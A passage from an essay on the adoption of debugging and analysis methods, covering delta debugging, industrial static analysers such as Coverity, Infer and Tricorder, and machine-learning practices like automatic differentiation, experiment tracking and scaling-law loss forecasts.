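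Debuggers spread far beyond their inventors and help engineers decide which line to change, but they still don't run by default. Engineers can also debug by adding code that prints a few values, which Eager says may be the better choice for some work, such as kernel drivers.

### Three things debugging requires

To debug a program, engineers need a failure they can reproduce, a way to trace the machine's state to something they can edit, and a statement of what should have happened.

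A post-mortem can reveal a cause after a single failure, but engineers need to reproduce the failure to check that they have fixed it. Suppose a program crashes in one run out of 20. An engineer changes a line and then sees 20 runs without a crash. Even if the change did nothing, this would happen 36% of the time (0.95^20 ≈ 0.36). The engineer would need 59 clean runs to bring that chance below 5%.

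The symbol table maps memory addresses to the source code. Without it, an engineer might learn that the number at some address is wrong but not which line to correct. Changing the number in a debugger doesn't correct the code. Someone could replace 45 with 35 while the payroll program is paused, but the program would make the same mistake the next day.

People often don't write down what counts as correct behaviour, because everyone agrees that a program should not crash. To recognise a wrong answer, somebody has to know the right one, or at least some property that it must have. In the annotated copy of Alan Turing's programming handbook at the University of Manchester, an editor credits him with anticipating later work on proving programs correct. That work uses statements about what must be true of the machine at chosen points in a program, which also help with debugging. If `hours` must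 never exceed 40 at line 42, a value of 45 there shows that the mistake happened earlier.

### Delta debugging

Once engineers can reproduce a failure and recognize it automatically, a computer can do part of the search for the cause. Zeller and Hildebrandt (2002) described a method for this, delta debugging, in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*. It aims to reduce a large input that makes a program fail to a small one that still does.

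The method needs an input made up of units, such as lines or characters, and an automated test. The test has three possible results: the failure occurred, the program worked, or the result was unclear, perhaps because the shortened input was no longer valid. The algorithm, ddmin, starts with the whole input and sets n to 2:

1. Divide the current input into n chunks of roughly equal size and test each chunk alone. If one causes the failure, keep only that chunk, set n to 2 and repeat.
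2. If no chunk does, test the input with each chunk removed in turn. If the failure still occurs, leave that chunk out for good, reduce n by one (but not below 2) and repeat.
3. If neither step shortened the input, double n, up to the number of units, and repeat. If every chunk is already a single unit, stop.

A four-line file might crash a program only when lines 1 and 4 are both present. Neither half contains both lines, so cutting the file in half would not isolate the cause.

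| Test | Lines kept | Result | What the algorithm does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2 | No crash | Tests the other half |
| 2 | 3, 4 | No crash | Divides the file into four chunks |
| 3–6 | Each line alone | No crash | Removes one line at a time |
| 7 | 2, 3, 4 | No crash | Restores line 1 and removes line 2 |
| 8 | 1, 3, 4 | Crash | Discards line 2 |
| 9 | 1, 4 | Crash | Discards line 3 |

The algorithm then stops, because the earlier tests show that neither remaining line causes a crash alone. It guarantees that removing any single unit from the result would make the failure disappear, but removing two or more together might leave a smaller input that still fails. Finding the smallest possible failing input could mean testing almost every combination of units, and the number of combinations doubles with each extra unit. For an input of k units, ddmin needs at most k² + 3k tests. If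 one unit alone causes the failure, and every input that contains it fails, about 2 log₂ k tests are enough. For 896 lines, that is about 20 tests at best and 805,504 at worst.

Zeller and Hildebrandt tried the method on Mozilla, a web browser with more than 370 open bug reports in July 1999 that nobody had simplified. The developers were so far behind that they offered volunteers a signed T-shirt for simplifying 20. One user had reported that the browser crashed while printing a particular page. Zeller and Hildebrandt recorded the steps, which included 95 user actions, and had a program replay shorter and shorter versions. After 82 runs, three actions were left: pressing Alt and P to open the print window, pressing the mouse button on "Print", and releasing it. Another 57 runs reduced the page from 896 lines to one. Together, the two searches took 35 minutes. A further search by characters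 cut the line to the tag `<SELECT>`, which creates a menu.

The developers learned from this that printing a menu crashed the browser, but they still had to find the faulty line in its code. Zeller had earlier applied the method to changes in a program's code, which brings the search closer to something an engineer can edit, provided that an older version worked.

The result also depends on how precisely the test defines the failure. The method requires only an automated test for whether the expected failure is present, according to the project page at Saarland University. Zeller and Hildebrandt fed random characters to NROFF, a program that formats documents, and counted any crash as the failure. The algorithm shortened one input from 1,000 characters to 2. When they required the crash to happen at the same place, with the same functions on the call stack, 60 characters remained. The 2 characters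 had caused a different crash, so an engineer who relied on them could have fixed that bug and left the original one in place.

### Bugs that cause no error message

Wilkes and colleagues had already warned about programs that seem to run normally but calculate the wrong numbers, and advised programmers to always check the results. Cox describes one mistake in Wilkes's Airy program that went undiagnosed for 41 years. The program used a single-precision number where it needed a double-precision one.

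A bug in the code that trains a neural network can be just as easy to miss, because a network may learn fairly well even when some of its training examples are wrong. Suppose a team trains a network to recognize road signs and mirrors half the images at random to add variety. Mirroring a "turn left" sign produces a "turn right" sign, but the code keeps the old label. The program finishes without an error message, and the network identifies 91% of the test signs correctly, instead of the 94% it would have reached with correct labels.

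The team can reproduce this failure only approximately. Training starts from random weights and usually takes the examples in random order, so two runs of the same code can give different accuracies. The team can use the same random choices in every run, but then it learns how the code performs under only that one set. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of about 0.5 percentage points, a drop of three points is easy to see. If the bug lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, the team would need about 23 runs of each version before the expected difference reached twice its standard error. At that rate, the nine tests in the four-line example would take 207 training runs. Delta debugging is practical when a test takes seconds, but few teams could use it when each test means training a large model many times.

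The training code has a symbol table like any other program, so an engineer could set a breakpoint just after the mirroring step, look at an image and its label, and see the mistake. But low accuracy doesn't show whether the fault is in that step, the network's design, the training settings or the original labels. The effect of the mistake is spread through the trained network's weights, and no table links them to lines of source code.

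It is also hard to state what should have happened. If last month's version reached 94%, a team that now gets 91% can check what changed since, but a team with a new model has no earlier figure to compare with, and 91% may look like a success.

The team can write down what should be true at earlier points. Before training, a network that gives equal probability to ten kinds of sign should have an average error of about 2.3 (the natural logarithm of 10) on the usual measure. A working network should also be able to memorize ten training images almost perfectly. Both checks can catch serious mistakes with little effort, but the road-sign code could pass them, because an untrained network hasn't yet learned from the wrong labels and a network can memorize wrong labels as well as right ones. Checking that the label changes when a "turn left" sign is mirrored would expose the bug immediately,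 but anyone who had thought of that check would probably have written the code correctly.

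## Why static analysis was slow to be adopted

Debugging usually begins after a program has failed, but a static analyser searches code without running it, so it can find faults that have never caused a failure. Bell Laboratories published a report on Lint, a checker for C programs, in 1978. Yet 35 years later, *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?* (Johnson, Song and colleagues, 2013) described such tools as underused. Developers ignored reports because too many were wrong, because they arrived too late, or because nobody had the job of acting on them, and more accurate analysis helps only with the first of these problems.

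### What a static analyser does

A pointer is a variable that holds the memory address of some data. A null pointer holds no valid address, and a program that tries to read data through one usually crashes. Suppose a payroll program contains these lines:

```
employee = find_employee(name)
rate = employee.hourly_rate
```

`find_employee` returns null if nobody on the payroll has the given name. An analyser traces the possible paths through the function, finds one that returns null, and follows that value to the next line, which uses it without a check. It then warns of a possible null pointer, even if no test has ever tried a misspelt name.

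*Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (Distefano et al., 2019) gives an example from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. Infer, one of Facebook's analysers, warned that a pointer might be null two lines after the program set it. The null came from a function several calls away, and Infer's trace of its path had 61 steps. Facebook's team reported this and 14 other faults to OpenSSL's developers, who fixed them all.

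The payroll warning could still be a false alarm. Perhaps users pick the name from a menu of current employees, so the search never fails. To rule out the fault, the analyser would have to determine where the menu gets its names and whether anyone can leave the payroll before the search runs. If it can't, it must either warn and risk a false alarm, or give no warning and risk missing a crash.

Every static analyser must sometimes miss a fault, raise a false alarm or fail to answer. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually finish. Suppose an analyser always answered correctly whether a program has a null pointer fault. We could then take any program that uses no pointers and add a last line that reads data through a null pointer. The new program would have a fault exactly when the original one finishes, so the analyser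 could tell whether any such program finishes, which Turing showed to be impossible.

The proof doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary code, and a good analyser may rarely be wrong. But Distefano and colleagues write that in practice, reducing false alarms often means missing more faults. For instance, an analyser that reports only the most likely faults will leave out some real ones. Alarms based on a model's activations involve the same trade-off.

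### False alarms

In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later*, Bessey, Block and colleagues (2010) describe how they turned a university research tool into Coverity, a product that about 700 customers had licensed by the end of 2009. To win a customer, an engineer from the company would run the tool on millions of lines of unfamiliar code and present the results soon afterwards, often the same day, which left no time to pick out the best reports.

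The first obstacle was getting Coverity's tool to run on customers' systems. An early version relied on customers building their programs with `make`, a standard utility that one potential customer had never heard of. At another company, the tool misread a directory name, and the build then deleted every file on the machine. Customers' compilers also accepted code that broke the official rules of C, and when Coverity's tool rejected that code, the customers blamed Coverity. Few of these problems had come up in the laboratory, where the inventors had checked only a handful of programs.

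Even after the tool was working, false alarms could put people off. Bessey and colleagues aimed to keep false reports below 20%, and found that more than 30% easily caused problems. People then ignored the tool or dismissed complicated real faults as false, which lowered their trust further. The first reports mattered most, and people could give up on the tool after about three false ones in a row. If false alarms occur at random, the first three reports will all be false in 0.8% of trials when the overall share is 20%, and in 12.5% when it is 50%. The thresholds come from the sellers' experience, and the article gives no supporting data.

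Coverity's developers kept false alarms down partly by letting the tool miss faults. It skipped kinds of code that caused many false alarms, sometimes whole files. Customers seldom noticed a missed fault, although some planted bugs to test the tool, or checked whether it found one that had hurt them the week before.

Google set a stricter limit for Tricorder, its platform for posting analysers' results as comments in code review, where a second engineer reads a change before it enters the company's shared code. Analysers in code review must keep "effective false positives" below 10%. *Tricorder* (Sadowski, van Gogh and colleagues, 2015) defines these as reports that developers choose not to act on, even when the reports are correct. *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) says that Sadowski first chose the number "somewhat arbitrarily",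 though it seemed to suit developers.

Tricorder's team monitors each analyser through buttons beside its comments. A reviewer can click "Please fix", an author can click "Apply fix", and either can click "Not useful". The 2015 paper defines the not-useful rate as

"Not useful" clicks ÷ ("Not useful" + "Please fix" + "Apply fix" clicks)

In 2015, the team put an analyser on probation if its "Not useful" rate reached 10%, and might switch it off above 25%. By 2018, the team disabled analysers above 10% until their authors had improved them. Developers were clicking "Not useful" about 250 times a day, "Please fix" more than 5,000 times and "Apply fix" about 3,000 times, so about 3% of these clicks were "Not useful".

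The rate is the share of clicks that are complaints, so it doesn't show that developers acted on 97% of the comments. If an analyser posts 1,000 comments and gets 45 requests for a fix and 5 complaints, its rate is 10%, whatever happened to the other 950. Some developers who don't click have ignored the comment, and others have fixed the code in their own editor. Sadowski and colleagues concede that clicks are an imperfect measure, but consider them a good signal of annoyance. Whoever wrote an analyser with a high rate has to improve it or see it removed from code review.

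### Correct reports that users dismissed

Developers also rejected correct bug reports. One potential Coverity customer had code that wrote just past the end of an array, which can corrupt memory, and insisted that the C standard allowed it. Bessey and colleagues say they once expected technology to eliminate false positives, but changed their minds because people commonly labelled reports they didn't understand as false.

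More sophisticated analysis could make the problem worse. A user has to retrace the analysis to check a report, and each extra step is another chance to get lost. For many years Coverity left out checks for concurrency errors, in which parts of a program that run at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors without much difficulty, but many users couldn't follow the explanation. Coverity's developers could make the analysis that suppressed false alarms as complicated as they liked, because users never saw the reports it removed.

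Rewording a warning is sometimes enough to stop developers from dismissing it as false. One Google check warned developers when they passed too many values to a function that inserts values into a message. About once a week, someone complained that the warning was wrong because the number of values matched the number of placeholders. The check was right each time, since the function accepted only the placeholder `%s` and the developer had used a different one. The complaints stopped after the team rewrote the warning to explain this. Sadowski and colleagues traced 75% of the bug reports filed against another analyser to misread wording.

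Johnson and colleagues' interviews also suggest that false alarms were only part of the problem. They interviewed 16 professional developers at one large company and four graduate students with industry experience. Nineteen of the 20 complained about how hard the results were to understand, 17 about customizing the tools and 15 about fitting the tools into their work. Fourteen complained about the output, a category that included false alarms, the number of warnings and how the tool displayed them. Some thought false alarms would be less of a burden if the tools presented them better.

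Despite the paper's title, all 20 developers had used static analysis tools, so the study can't explain why others never tried one. The numbers measure how many developers raised a problem, which may differ from how many gave up a tool because of it.

### Reports that arrive too late

Facebook provides the clearest evidence that timing matters. At first, Infer ran once a night on the company's entire Android code and produced a list of issues. Its developers reviewed the list by hand and assigned 20 to 30 issues to the engineers who seemed best able to fix them. The developers believed that fewer than 20% of Infer's reports were false, which would have met Coverity's target. Yet Distefano and colleagues report that the engineers fixed almost none of the issues they were assigned.

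The team then ran Infer on each change engineers submitted for code review and posted its findings there as comments. The fix rate rose to over 70%, though the analysis and the share of false alarms were the same. An undated post by Facebook gives the rate in code review as around 80%.

An engineer who gets a report about old code has to put aside the current task and remember how the old code works, whereas during code review the engineer is already thinking about the code. Defects also take longer to fix when they are found later. According to Facebook's *Fix Fast* (2021), engineers can fix a defect in minutes while writing the code and in hours during review, but a fix can take days once the defect has reached production.

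This was an uncontrolled comparison in which more than the timing changed. The nightly list covered old faults anywhere in the code, while the comments normally covered only faults that the code change had introduced. The comments also went to the person who had just written the code, who was more likely to consider them relevant. The difference is far too large to be chance, even with 20 to 30 issues, but it is impossible to tell how much of it came from timing.

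The faults may also have mattered less by the time they reached the nightly list. Developers at Google judged 74% of the issues they saw as compiler errors to be real problems, but only 21% when they received patches for the same kind of error in code already in use. The 2018 article attributes the difference to a survivor effect, because testing and code review have usually caught the serious errors by the time code is in use.

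Moving warnings into code review is not enough if developers distrust them. Google had already tried this with FindBugs, a Java analyser. In 2006 the company ran FindBugs every night and put the results on a dashboard, which few engineers visited. Later it posted the warnings in code review, but some were stale or delayed, and the system sometimes presented old issues as new. Developers lost confidence in the tool because of effective false positives. Each developer could also filter the warnings, so colleagues saw different results for the same code. Google dropped the system in 2011, when it replaced its code-review tool. By 2014, only 35 developers at Google used the command-line version of FindBugs, 20 of them just once.

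Better analysis can help with timing by making the analyser faster. Infer could take more than an hour to check a whole program, which is too long for code review. It therefore summarizes what each function can do, such as "may return null", and uses the summary wherever the program calls that function. When an engineer changes one function, Infer doesn't have to analyse all the others again, so it can check a change in about 15 minutes.

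### Reports nobody is responsible for

Even an accurate and timely report is of little use if nobody has a reason to act on it. When Bessey and colleagues showed potential customers a serious memory error, some shrugged and said the program would crash and somebody would call. Others said the code's author had left years ago. The engineer who ran the tool was often a different person, whose job was to make sure every step of the nightly build finished without an error.

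Managers could even have reason to dislike a better tool. One company fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that Coverity had found, then installed a new version, which found 3,600. The manager was furious because the upgrade seemed to have undone the team's work.

Setting aside time for old warnings helps somewhat. In May 2009, hundreds of Google engineers spent a week on FindBugs warnings. They reviewed 3,954 of the 9,473 warnings and filed bug reports for 1,746, but fixed only 640, or 16% of those reviewed. Many of the warnings described real bugs that weren't important enough to fix.

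A separate list of late reports can work when someone has the job of reading it and the faults are serious. Facebook also built Zoncolan, an analyser for security and privacy faults. Facebook's security engineers review its list of warnings about existing code and ask the responsible product team to fix the real ones. In six months, this list led to action on 122 severe issues, while Zoncolan's checks on new changes prevented another 211. Part of the trouble with Infer's list may therefore have been that the engineers who received it had other work to do.

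To remove some faults from old code, the Google team behind Error Prone, an analyser built into the Java compiler, wrote or generated patches and sent them to the code's owners for approval. In a survey of developers who received these patches, 57% were happy to get them, 41% were neutral and 2% were unhappy. Once the old faults were gone, the team made the check a compiler error, so that new code with the same fault would not compile. A check that can stop work must have almost no false alarms, which excludes many useful checks.

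### Recent evidence

False alarms are still the most common complaint in research on security analysers. *On Improving the Adoption, Usability, and Retention of Static Application Security Testing* (2026), a literature review, found them in more than two-thirds of the papers it covered, nearly twice as many as the next complaint, poor output. That count reflects what researchers write about, and doesn't show that false alarms are the main reason analysers go unused. *Automating Static Code Analysis Through CI/CD Pipeline Integration* (2026) mentions a more basic obstacle, which is that some companies let only senior developers or security officers see the results.

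Records of unfixed warnings can't settle the question either. *A Large-Scale Collection Of (Non-)Actionable Static Code Analysis Reports* (2025) classifies a warning as non-actionable if developers never addressed it, but acknowledges that they may not have known about it. The study generated the warnings by running the analysers on open projects, and it couldn't reliably identify which projects already used them. It considers this problem less likely in well-maintained projects.

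Companies also disagree about which errors to accept. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) cites a survey by Christakis and Bird in which developers at Microsoft were willing to miss some faults in return for far fewer false alarms. According to *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), the Chinese technology company Tencent instead puts finding every possible bug ahead of avoiding false alarms, and its analyser, BkCheck, checks each change before it can enter the shared code.

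In the study's sample from Tencent, 328 of the 433 reports were false, or about 76%. The researchers had left out many other false alarms because the code was incomplete or unavailable, and they estimated that including those would raise the share above 90%. At that rate, engineers would have to inspect at least ten reports to find each real bug. Even so, the interviews at Tencent indicate that reviewers take the alarms seriously. Coverity's customers could ignore a tool when a third of its reports were wrong, but Tencent's developers presumably have to deal with BkCheck's alarms before they can submit their work.

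## Three methods that became routine in machine learning

Training a large neural network requires computing gradients, whereas developers can release a program without running a static analyser. Automatic differentiation, the method that computes gradients, now comes with every major library for building networks. Engineers also record what happens during each training run, and developers of large models forecast how well a model will do before they spend most of the money on it. Automatic differentiation took more than 40 years to reach most people who train networks, while forecasting took about three.

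### Automatic differentiation

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its error, which is measured by a single number called the loss. Choosing the adjustments requires the gradient, which lists the rate at which the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. A simple way to find the gradient is to run the model once, then raise each weight in turn by a tiny amount, run the model again and compare the losses. A model with n weights would need n + 1 runs. With a billion weights and a tenth of a second per run, a single training step would take more than three years.

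Reverse-mode automatic differentiation finds every entry with one run of the model and one pass backwards through the same calculation. The function y = x₁·x₂ + sin(x₁) is small enough to follow by hand. With x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5, the computer first works forwards and keeps each result:

- a = x₁·x₂ = 10
- b = sin(x₁) = 0.909
- y = a + b = 10.909

It then works backwards from y and calculates how strongly y responds to a small change in each quantity:

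1. y is the sum of a and b, so a small change in either one changes y by the same amount. Both a and b get the value 1.
2. b is sin(x₁), which changes at the rate cos(x₁) = −0.416, so x₁ gets −0.416.
3. a is x₁·x₂, which changes at the rate x₂ = 5 when x₁ changes and at the rate x₁ = 2 when x₂ changes. So x₁ gets another 5, and x₂ gets 2.
4. x₁ affects y by two routes, and the computer adds them: 5 − 0.416 = 4.584. The gradient is (4.584, 2).

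Raising x₁ from 2 to 2.001 does raise y by about 0.004584.

The backward pass visits each operation once and does a small, fixed amount of work there, so the computation it needs depends on the length of the calculation and hardly at all on the number of inputs. One pass is enough because y is a single number. A function with ten outputs would need up to ten backward passes, but training uses only one output, the loss. In *Automatic Differentiation in Machine Learning*, Baydin, Pearlmutter and colleagues (2015) report that a gradient takes less than six times as much computation as the function itself, and typically two to three times as much. They timed a function from physical chemistry. The gradient took 2.16 times as long as the function with 8 inputs and 1.96 times as long with 50. Estimating the gradient by changing one input at a time took 6.93 times as long as the function with 8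 inputs and 28.63 times as long with 50.

The method needs a lot of memory. In the example, the computer had to store x₁ and x₂ to find the rates in steps 2 and 3, and a long calculation has many more values to store. Programs can save memory by storing only some of these values and recalculating the rest. Baydin and colleagues mention one case in which this reduced memory use by up to 95% and increased computing time by 33%.

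### From rounding errors to PyTorch

Several people invented the reverse mode separately, often for purposes unrelated to learning. Griewank (2012), in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?*, mentions a chemical engineer, Ostrowski, who used it around 1965. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student in Helsinki, devised it in 1970 to estimate how rounding errors add up. He published some of the work in English only in 1976 and did not present it as an efficient way to compute gradients. Griewank recalls that it drew little attention until he called Linnainmaa in the late 1980s. Griewank had rediscovered the method in 1987, after a colleague challenged him to find a function whose gradient necessarily took much more computation than the function itself.

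In 1980 Bernt Speelpenning wrote what Baydin and colleagues consider the first truly automatic version. It took a program in a general-purpose language and produced the code for its gradient. By 1996 Argonne National Laboratory had described ADIFOR, which did this for Fortran programs. Engineers used such tools to simulate fluids and the atmosphere.

Neural-network researchers had their own special case of the reverse mode, backpropagation, which applies it to a network's error. Rumelhart and colleagues popularized it in 1986 and learned only afterwards that someone else had already published it. For decades, machine-learning researchers often worked out the formulas for each new model by hand and then programmed them. This was slow and error-prone, but it worked, so few looked for a general tool. In *Automatic Differentiation of Algorithms for Machine Learning* (2014), Baydin and Pearlmutter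 wrote that practitioners still made "scant use" of the tools available.

That changed once the method came with libraries that people wanted for other reasons, such as running networks on graphics processors. In Theano, described in 2012, and TensorFlow, from 2015, users defined a network in a small special-purpose language and the library worked out the gradient. (Theano used a hybrid of this method and the manipulation of formulas.) Loops and conditions were awkward in these languages, and mistakes were hard to debug. PyTorch, from 2017, records the operations while an ordinary program runs and then goes back through them, so users can write loops and conditions as they normally would. The line `loss.backward()` computes the whole gradient.

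The method is also accurate to the precision of the machine's arithmetic, but Baydin and colleagues warn that it computes the derivative of the program as written. If the code approximates a function, the method differentiates the approximation. Likewise, the team that mirrored its road signs but kept the old labels would have got an accurate gradient of the wrong loss. Anyone who doubts a gradient can change one weight slightly and compare the resulting change in the loss with the change calculated from the gradient.

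### Experiment tracking

A large training run can last weeks, so engineers log a few numbers at every step or every few steps to catch problems before the run ends.

The most familiar display is the loss curve, which plots the loss against the number of steps. For a language model, the loss is usually the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token (a word or part of a word) that came next. The curve normally falls steeply and then levels off. If it stays flat from the start, the engineer will probably stop the run and look for a bug. If it jumps and does not come back down, the engineer can return to an earlier saved copy of the weights. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that the early part of a curve roughly predicts the loss after much longer training, which gives engineers a reason to abandon a poor run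 early.

The gradient norm measures the overall size of the gradient. It is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so a gradient of (3, 4) has a norm of 5. If the norm usually stays near 1 and suddenly reaches 50, the next update could undo much of what the model has learned. An engineer might lower the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step, or skip the examples that caused the jump. Many engineers also set a cap in advance. With a cap of 1, the training code divides every entry of that gradient by 50 and continues training. The code uses the norm this way thousands of times without anyone looking at it.

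Stored run records help engineers choose between models or find out why one got worse. *Twelve quick tips for designing AI-driven HPC workflows*, a 2026 guide for scientists who use supercomputers, recommends saving the settings, dataset version, code version, random seed and type of machine along with the results. It warns that spreadsheets and text files make it hard to tell which configuration produced a given result. With the recommended records, the road-sign team could have seen that somebody had added a mirroring step before the accuracy fell.

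Tracking is hard to date because it grew out of practice and not out of a famous paper. *Asset Management in Machine Learning* (2021), a survey of tracking tools, used Google as well as research databases because many tools in practical use were unlikely to appear in research publications. TensorFlow came with TensorBoard, which draws loss curves in a web browser, and PyTorch later added a module that writes logs in the same format. *PyExperimenter* (Tornede, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) cites works from 2018 for MLflow, 2019 for Guild AI, 2020 for Weights & Biases and 2022 for Neptune. These tools all store and compare whole runs, and some are older than the works cited.

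Complete experiment records are still less standard than loss curves. *MLXP* (2024) cites earlier research that found tracking tools less mature than comparable tools for ordinary software, partly because users had to add tracking commands to their own code. Meta avoided this problem with its training profiler by putting hooks into PyTorch's optimizer. A system that starts the experiments itself can also avoid it. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) describes one in which language models run the experiments. It was designed to record every trial, and all 1,445 trials had a record.

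None of these works measures how often engineers are misled by a loss curve. This would be hard to measure, because an engineer who stops a run never finds out whether it would have recovered.

### Forecasting a large model's loss

A stopped run wastes some computing time, but a large model that finishes training with the wrong size or too little data can waste nearly all of it. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, point out that developers can usually afford to train a very large model only once. They can train many small ones first, though, and extrapolate. A common formula is

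L(C) = aC^b + c

where C is the amount of computation used in training, L is the final loss, and a, b and c come from the small runs. b is negative, so the first term shrinks as C grows, and c is a floor that no amount of computation can get below.

Suppose three small runs use 1, 10 and 100 units of computation and end with losses of 4.00, 3.20 and 2.72. The loss fell by 0.80 and then by 0.48, so the second drop is 60% of the first. If each further tenfold increase in computation also produces a drop 60% as large as the one before, the remaining drops add up to 0.72 and the loss approaches 2.00. The formula is then L = 2C^(−0.222) + 2, where L is the loss and C is the computation, and a run with 10,000 units should reach about 2.26.

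If the third run had ended at 2.74, the same calculation would give 2.32. An error of 0.02 in one small run therefore causes an error more than three times as large in the forecast. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) explains that, in general, the uncertainty grows with the distance from the small runs, and that having to estimate the floor increases it further.

Kaplan and colleagues had already fitted curves like this, but without a floor, to language models with up to 1.5 billion weights in 2020. Doubling the number of weights lowered the loss by about 5%. They concluded that developers with ten times as much computation should make the model 5.5 times larger but train it on only 1.8 times as much text.

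This advice turned out to be wrong, and many developers had followed it. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for the number of weights, N, and the number of training tokens, D:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that N and D should grow equally, so ten times the computation calls for about 3.2 times as much of each. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It used about as much computation as Gopher, which had 280 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, and outperformed it on a large range of tests. They attributed the earlier result partly to using the same learning-rate schedule for every run, which made training on less data look less effective than it could be. Most of the earlier models were also much smaller than theirs. A curve that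 fits its own data well can therefore still lead to a poor decision about a large model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a forecast for a commercial model. OpenAI fitted the formula with a floor to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, then predicted GPT-4's final loss on internal code excluded from the training data. It made the prediction shortly after the run began, without using partial results, and reports "high accuracy" but no figure for the error. The forecast came too late to inform the decision to start the run, but a loss higher than predicted could have warned OpenAI that something was wrong.

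OpenAI also used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation to predict how often GPT-4 would solve programming problems. It left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. The predictions were good for most groups, but GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

### How developers use forecasts in 2026

Companies now also use these curves to choose between training methods. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt its training process and fitted a curve to a series of small models. From this curve, Meta estimated that the new process needed less than a tenth of the computation of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, to reach the same performance. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta calls Muse Spark the first step on a "scaling ladder", in which each generation has to validate the last before the company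 trains a larger one. Both accounts rest on Meta's own figures.

Forecasts from outside the large companies are easier to check. Marin, an open project that trains language models, registered in advance a forecast of the final loss of a model with 25 billion weights. Its *About Delphi* reports that the actual loss came within 0.2% of the forecast. The training run used about 300 times as much computation as the forecast. Marin also published the data behind its figures and linked every row to the record of its run on Weights & Biases. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a curve to small models and then trained five larger ones with up to 113 times as much computation. The largest prediction error was 0.66%.

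A small percentage error can make a forecast look better than it is, because much of the loss is often the floor, which every model shares. In the made-up example above, the forecast of 2.32 is less than 3% too high, but the part of it above the floor of 2.00 is about 25% too high.

Developers also care more about what a model can do than about its loss. Krajewski et al. (2026), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, predicted test accuracy for training budgets up to 6.7 times larger than those of their small runs, far less than the 300 times over which Marin predicted loss. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, cite earlier work that found as few as 39% of tasks improved reliably with scale.

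Lourie and colleagues think scaling laws "have yet to fully deliver", and blame poor tuning. They tried different numbers of training configurations at each model size. With 4, they could see no curve, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one. Small models are particularly sensitive to the choice of configuration. At 4 million weights, only 7.9% of configurations came close to the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. The smallest models train in under an hour on one graphics processor, so the search is feasible, but most researchers try far fewer configurations. They also note that experiments, rather than the final run, now account for most of the cost of developing a model.

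The choice of small runs can make forecasts unreliable even when each run is well tuned. Many researchers follow Hoffmann and colleagues' advice and use a fixed number of tokens per weight, so that D is always, say, 20 times N. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, show that this makes the fit unstable. If α and β are nearly equal, as they often are, the terms A/N^α and B/D^β shrink almost in step, so researchers can estimate their sum but not each term. Many different values of A and B then fit the small runs equally well but give different forecasts for a model with a different ratio of data to weights.

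Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report in *Conformalized Scaling Laws* that developers still routinely use the forecasts for decisions that cost hundreds of millions of dollars, although the usual confidence intervals are too narrow outside the range of the small runs.

### What drove adoption

| | Automatic differentiation | Experiment tracking | Loss forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who uses it besides the inventors | Nearly everyone who trains neural networks | Many engineers, though nobody has a reliable count | Large developers and some scientists |
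| Is it the default? | Yes, in every major library | Usually for loss curves, less often for full records | Only where a developer has made it a standard step |
| What it decides | Every change to the weights | Whether to stop a run and which model to keep | Model size, amount of data and method of training |
| Known cost and error | Two to three times the cost of the function, almost no error | Little extra computing, unknown rate of misreadings | Many small runs, errors below 1% in the best published tests of loss |
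| Main reason for adoption | Necessity, then convenience | Convenience | The price of a failed run |

Automatic differentiation meets all four conditions for routine practice more fully than any other method so far. It spread when libraries made it unnecessary to write gradient code by hand, and when researchers had begun to try so many new designs that writing the code each time was a burden. Necessity alone doesn't explain the timing, because researchers needed gradients as much in 1986 as in 2015 and wrote the code by hand for most of that period.

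Tracking is the weakest of the three on error rates, but it spread anyway because drawing a loss curve takes almost no effort. Forecasting takes much more, and a developer whose models cost a few hundred dollars would do better to train them and look at the results. Forecasting is routine only for developers with a lot to lose, as Pfleeger's advice to count only the people a technology suits would suggest. Its record may also look better than it is, because companies have little reason to publish failed forecasts. Registering forecasts in advance, as Marin did, helps with this.

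None of the three methods requires knowing what a particular weight does. A gradient gives the effect of each weight on the loss, and a loss forecast needs only the total number of weights. Engineers can test a gradient by changing a weight and measuring the loss, and they can test a forecast by training the larger model. A claim that part of a network represents a certain concept has no such direct test.

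Redwine and Riddle's average of 17 years from idea to readiness for wide use fits these cases only if one chooses the dates to suit it. For automatic differentiation, 45 years passed between Linnainmaa's idea and TensorFlow, but only 16 between Speelpenning's program and ADIFOR. For loss forecasts, three years passed between Kaplan and colleagues' paper and the GPT-4 report, but the gap is 30 years if one starts with a 1993 study of how models improve with more data. Lourie and colleagues count that study as early work on the same problem. Tracking has no clear starting date.

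The fast and slow cases do differ in how closely the people who developed the idea were connected to those who could use it. Most of the people who wrote the 2020 paper worked at OpenAI, which was about to train larger models and could use the result at once. Linnainmaa worked on rounding errors, in a field whose results machine-learning researchers seldom read. According to Baydin and colleagues, the two fields were largely unaware of each other until very recently, and sometimes rediscovered each other's results.

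## Feature attribution in everyday data science

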